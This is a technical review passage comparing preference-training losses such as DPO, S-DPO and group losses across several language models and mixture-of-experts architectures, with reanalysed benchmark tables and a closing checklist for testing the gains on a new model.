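After their main tests on Llama2-7B, Chen and colleagues repeated SFT, DPO and S-DPO on Llama1-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-2.8B. These are the HR@1 scores:

| Training | Llama1-7B, LastFM | Mistral-7B, LastFM | Pythia-2.8B, LastFM | Llama1-7B, MovieLens | Mistral-7B, MovieLens | Pythia-2.8B, MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.5980 | 0.7828 | 0.1611 | 0.3895 | 0.4211 | 0.1053 |
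| DPO | 0.6084 | 0.7415 | 0.1896 | 0.3789 | 0.4421 | 0.1271 |
| S-DPO, K = 3 | 0.6285 | 0.7679 | 0.1948 | 0.4526 | 0.4421 | 0.1271 |
| S-DPO, K = 8 | 0.6365 | 0.7820 | 0.2200 | 0.4526 | 0.4947 | 0.1474 |

The S-DPO paper concludes that S-DPO "consistently outperformed the language modeling loss", meaning SFT. That is wrong for Mistral-7B on LastFM, where SFT has the best score. S-DPO with eight rejected titles scores 0.08 points lower, a difference of about two answers if the test had 2,500 outputs, so three more epochs of training only brought the model level with SFT. DPO ended 4.1 points below SFT. On the other five model-dataset pairs, S-DPO with eight rejected titles beats SFT by 3.9 to 7.4 points.

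The MovieLens test set has about 95 users, so the gains amount to correct recommendations for six more users with Llama1-7B, seven more with Mistral-7B and four more with Pythia. If, on Llama1-7B, only S-DPO was correct for ten users and only supervised fine-tuning was correct for four, an exact test would give p = 0.18.

S-DPO's lead over DPO is more consistent. With eight rejected titles, S-DPO beats DPO in all six columns, by 2.0 to 7.4 points. With three, it leads in four columns and ties in two. The columns are not independent tests, because all three models are tested on the same users, but DPO does not look like the better choice for any of these models.

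Pythia's scores should be interpreted separately because the model often failed to name a listed item. On LastFM, its valid ratio was 0.43 after SFT and stayed below 0.47 with S-DPO. The share of correct answers among valid outputs rose from 38% to 47% with eight rejected titles, so S-DPO did improve the model's choices. On MovieLens, the valid ratio rose from 0.57 to 0.87, but the share of correct answers among valid outputs fell from 19% to 17%, so the whole gain came from naming listed titles more often. More SFT, or a decoder that allows only listed titles, might have had the same effect. These results are therefore weak evidence of how S-DPO affects small models that have properly learned the task.

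### Whether a stronger SFT model leaves less to gain

On LastFM, the gain from S-DPO with eight rejected titles shrinks as the SFT model gets better: 5.9 points for Pythia, 3.9 for Llama1-7B and none for Mistral-7B. The smaller number of errors left to correct in a model that is right 78% of the time doesn't explain this pattern, because S-DPO removed 7% of Pythia's errors, 10% of Llama1-7B's and none of Mistral-7B's. On MovieLens, Mistral-7B had both the highest SFT score and the largest gain.

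The population optimum suggests one reason for the Mistral-7B result on LastFM. If SFT has already learned which title each kind of user is most likely to choose, comparison with random titles can't improve the model's first choice, and the rejected samples only add noise. That noise shrinks as K grows, and so did the shortfall from SFT, which was 4.1 points for DPO, 1.5 for S-DPO with three rejected titles, and 0.1 for S-DPO with eight.

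A simpler explanation is poor tuning. Chen and colleagues studied β on Llama2-7B and seem to have used the same β and learning rate for every other model. A learning rate that suits Llama2-7B may be too high for Mistral-7B. If S-DPO clearly outperformed SFT at a lower rate, the first explanation would be wrong.

Preference training can be worthwhile even when the SFT model is already strong. The reasoning model of Yang and colleagues had already had large-scale SFT, yet methods that also used its wrong solutions outperformed further SFT on its correct ones.

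The choice of base model can matter more than the choice of loss. On LastFM, replacing Llama1-7B with Mistral-7B raised the SFT score by 18.5 points, nearly five times what S-DPO added to Llama1-7B. On MovieLens, the same change added only 3.2 points, less than S-DPO did. A developer who can choose the base model should compare candidates' SFT scores before spending time on preference losses.

### Group losses at 4, 7 and 32 billion parameters

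The offline experiments by Leng and colleagues cover a wider range of model sizes and use mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction-following benchmarks. The table gives average scores. All the preference losses include the NLL term.

| Training | Gemma-3-4B | Olmo-3-7B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model at the start | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| RFT | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO, one random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
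| DPO, best against worst answer | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
| Margin (DMPO extended) | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| MPO | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| All-pairs DPO | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| Averaged S-DPO | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |

Every group loss beats RFT on every model, by 2.0 to 3.0 points on Gemma, 8.2 to 9.3 on the smaller Olmo and 5.3 to 7.4 on the larger one. The group losses beat DPO with a random pair only on the two Olmo models. On Gemma, averaged S-DPO ties with DPO and the other three group losses score slightly lower.

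Training on only the best and worst answers is a harder baseline to beat. Leng and colleagues write that it narrows the gap but leaves their conclusion unchanged. That holds on the 7-billion-parameter model, where all four group losses beat this baseline by at most 1.5 points. On the 32-billion-parameter model, only MPO and all-pairs DPO beat it, while averaged S-DPO ties and the margin loss is 0.9 points behind.

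The averages are also not quite comparable between models, because Leng and colleagues left the two AIME competitions out of the Gemma average, judging its scores too low to be meaningful. The next table shows the average lead of the four group losses on only the 13 benchmarks common to all three models.

| Baseline | Gemma-3-4B | Olmo-3-7B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 2.4 | 8.2 | 5.5 |
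| DPO, one random pair | −0.5 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| DPO, best against worst answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

On the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, most of the group losses' advantage over DPO with a random pair comes from hard mathematics problems in two AIME competitions. The group losses scored 10 points higher than DPO on these competitions, which have 60 problems in total. On the nine benchmarks outside mathematics, they averaged 0.7 points lower than DPO.

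Preference optimisation moved scores on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in opposite directions on the two Olmo models. The smaller model's score rose from 17.5 to between 21 and 31 with every preference loss. The larger model's score fell from 30.0 to 19.1 with random-pair DPO and to between 12 and 22 with the group losses, but by less than two points with RFT. An overall average hides such drops, and the smaller model's results would not have predicted the larger model's.

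### Size, family and settings change together

The experiment can't establish whether models need more than 4 billion parameters to benefit from groups, because the smallest model is a Gemma and the other two are Olmos. Leng and colleagues also trained the Gemma SFT checkpoint themselves and took their prompts from a dataset released with Olmo 3. In their online mathematics experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base, which also has 4 billion parameters, scored 0.9 to 1.9 points higher with groups than with DPO. Size alone therefore doesn't rule out a gain, although the task and the source of the answers were different in that experiment.

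The settings also differ between the models. For the two smaller models, Leng and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt and, for most methods, reported the result from the best of four β values. For the largest, they had limited computing power, so they used eight answers and fixed β at 2. That value was the worst setting for the margin loss on the 7-billion-parameter model, and it may also explain why that loss did poorly at 32 billion.

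Some of the group-size runs on the smaller Olmo allow a closer match. They also used eight answers and β = 2:

| Comparison | Olmo-3-7B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| All-pairs DPO minus random-pair DPO | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Averaged S-DPO minus random-pair DPO | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| All-pairs DPO minus best-against-worst DPO | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Averaged S-DPO minus best-against-worst DPO | 1.3 | 0.0 |

The gain from all-pairs DPO was the same at both model sizes, while the gain from averaged S-DPO was smaller on the larger model. Each setting was run only once, so that difference could be due to chance. This comparison is the study's best evidence on the effect of size, and it shows no sign that the gain grows with the model.

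On Gemma, the result depends on β. At β = 2, the only value tried for the best-against-worst baseline, that baseline scored 31.7, random-pair DPO scored 31.8, and the four group losses averaged 30.7. The group losses matched pairwise training only after tuning. The best β on Gemma was 10 for random-pair DPO and 5 for averaged S-DPO, but 2 for both on the smaller Olmo. Copying β from one model to another could therefore make a loss appear not to transfer.

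*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) adds a result for a still smaller model, Llama 3.2-1B Instruct. Its method, λ-DPO, trains the model to match a target distribution over a list of answers and mixes several kinds of preference. It averaged 46.2% on six general benchmarks, against 43.7% for both DPO and SimPO, a pairwise loss without a reference model. The comparison has two weaknesses. The mixing may account for some of the gain, and DPO and SimPO scored identically on MMLU (47.52%) and TruthfulQA (26.07%), which suggests that neither had changed the model much.

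### DynamicPO on newer base models

Hu and colleagues tested DynamicPO on Llama2-7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and later repeated the LastFM runs on different hardware. All the runs start from 15 random rejected titles. The table shows HR@1 for DMPO, first without DynamicPO and then with it.

| Base model | LastFM | LastFM, repeated | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.585 → 0.666 | 0.588 → 0.675 | 0.535 → 0.673 |
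| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.623 → 0.733 | 0.605 → 0.731 | 0.665 → 0.764 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.589 → 0.643 | 0.569 → 0.645 | 0.662 → 0.736 |

DynamicPO helped in all nine comparisons, by 5.4 to 13.8 points, and the repeated runs gave similar gains. The benefit of dropping easy rejected titles from DMPO therefore isn't limited to Llama2-7B.

But both methods use several rejected titles, and the table has no SFT or DPO scores for the two newer models, so it can't show whether preference training was worthwhile on them. DMPO with 15 random titles is also a weak baseline, because DMPO did better with three on Llama2-7B. Hu and colleagues tested S-DPO only on Llama2-7B, where DynamicPO added less than a point.

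The base model again made a large difference. On Goodreads, DMPO scored about 13 points higher on either newer model than on Llama2-7B, roughly the gain that DynamicPO gave on Llama2-7B. Unlike Llama2-7B, the newer models had also received general instruction tuning, so their advantage may not come from pre-training alone.

### Mixture-of-experts and other architectures

A mixture-of-experts model replaces many of its layers with sets of smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. This lets the model have many parameters but use only some of them at each step. Routing can be an additional source of failure in preference training.

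Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) report in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* that their mixture-of-experts model scored lower on benchmarks after pairwise DPO than it had after SFT, while the same recipe caused no such fall on a dense model. The mixture-of-experts model has 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for each token. In 26 of its 27 layers, the router picks 6 of 64 experts, and two more experts process every token. The preferred answers in the DPO data were reasoning written by Qwen3-32B, and the rejected ones were reasoning written by the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The loss converged even though the benchmark scores fell.

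They traced the problem to load balancing, which keeps the router from overusing a few experts. One mechanism adjusts a bias on each expert's score after every step, at a rate of 0.001, and the other adds a small term to the loss. Liu and colleagues had set both for the higher learning rates of pre-training and SFT. During DPO the model's weights change slowly, but the biases can keep moving at their old rate and send tokens to different experts.

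| Change in routing since SFT | Load balancing on | Load balancing off |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens whose top expert changed | 54% | 5% |
| Overlap between the old and new sets of six experts | 0.42 | 0.94 |

The overlap is the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so 0.42 means that about 3.5 of the six experts stayed the same. Liu and colleagues report that, with both mechanisms off, DPO improved helpfulness and response quality while preserving reasoning.

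Their experiment used one rejected answer per prompt. Using several could make the problem worse for two reasons, both untested. Load balancing responds to all the text in a batch, and at K = 15 there are 15 rejected answers for each preferred one, so it would adjust the router mainly to text that the model should learn to avoid. Routing changes also add noise to the implicit rewards, because the frozen reference model keeps the old routing. At a high β, S-DPO could then give most of the gradient weight to whichever rejected answer had its reward raised most by the noise.

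Mixtral-8×7B, the larger model in the NCA experiments, is also a mixture of experts. Pairwise DPO lowered its average score but not that of the dense Mistral-7B. Some of the largest falls were on simple word problems, with SVAMP dropping from 85.9 to 67.3 and ASDiv from 87.5 to 75.7. This looks like the Instella result, but NCA raised Mixtral's average on the same data, so the architecture can't be the whole cause. Unlike Mistral-7B, Mixtral had also already undergone SFT on the preferred answers. Chen, He and colleagues varied the number of answers per prompt only on Mistral-7B.

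At a much larger scale, *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes DPO training for Ling, a mixture-of-experts model with about 300 billion parameters. For tasks with definite answers, its developers chose prompts that the model solved roughly 20% to 60% of the time and sampled several answers to each. This gave them the data for a group loss, but they trained on pairs of the best and worst answers. They also observed that adding data by repeating prompts did not necessarily improve DPO. This suggests caution about turning each group into many separate pairs, but it isn't evidence about losses that compare the answers jointly.

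None of these studies used an encoder-decoder model, in which one part of the network processes the prompt and another generates the answer, so it is not known whether the gain carries over to that architecture. The losses would work there without modification because they depend only on the log-probability of each answer. The encoder could also process each prompt once for all K + 1 answers.

### Testing the gain on a new model

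Comparing gains between two models takes more data than detecting a gain on one. If scores are near 50%, a three-point difference between the gains equals two standard errors at about 4,400 questions per run, by the earlier calculation. That is twice as many questions as a three-point gain on one model needs. Most of the effort in the following steps goes to the developer's own model.

1. Check that the SFT model is suitable for the test. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) selects models that are strong enough to learn from the preference pairs but have not saturated the benchmarks. Gemma's AIME scores failed the first condition. For a recommender, bring the valid ratio close to one before adding a preference loss.
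2. Start four runs from the same SFT checkpoint: further SFT on the preferred answers, DPO with the strongest available pair, DPO on all the pairs, and the group loss. If further SFT does as well as the others, use it.
3. Tune β and the learning rate again for every method on the new model, with the same number of trials for each. Don't carry over the best values from another family.
4. Use a smaller model from the same family for the first trials, with the same data, group size and tuning. Treat its results as a guide to settings, and repeat at least the best-pair baseline and the group loss at full size.
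5. Report each benchmark separately as well as the average, and repeat the closest comparisons with new random seeds. A gain confined to 60 competition problems matters little to a developer who is building a chat assistant.
6. For a mixture-of-experts model, switch off load balancing during preference training and record how many tokens change their top expert relative to the SFT model. If the share climbs towards the 54% that Liu and colleagues saw, fix the routing before judging the loss.
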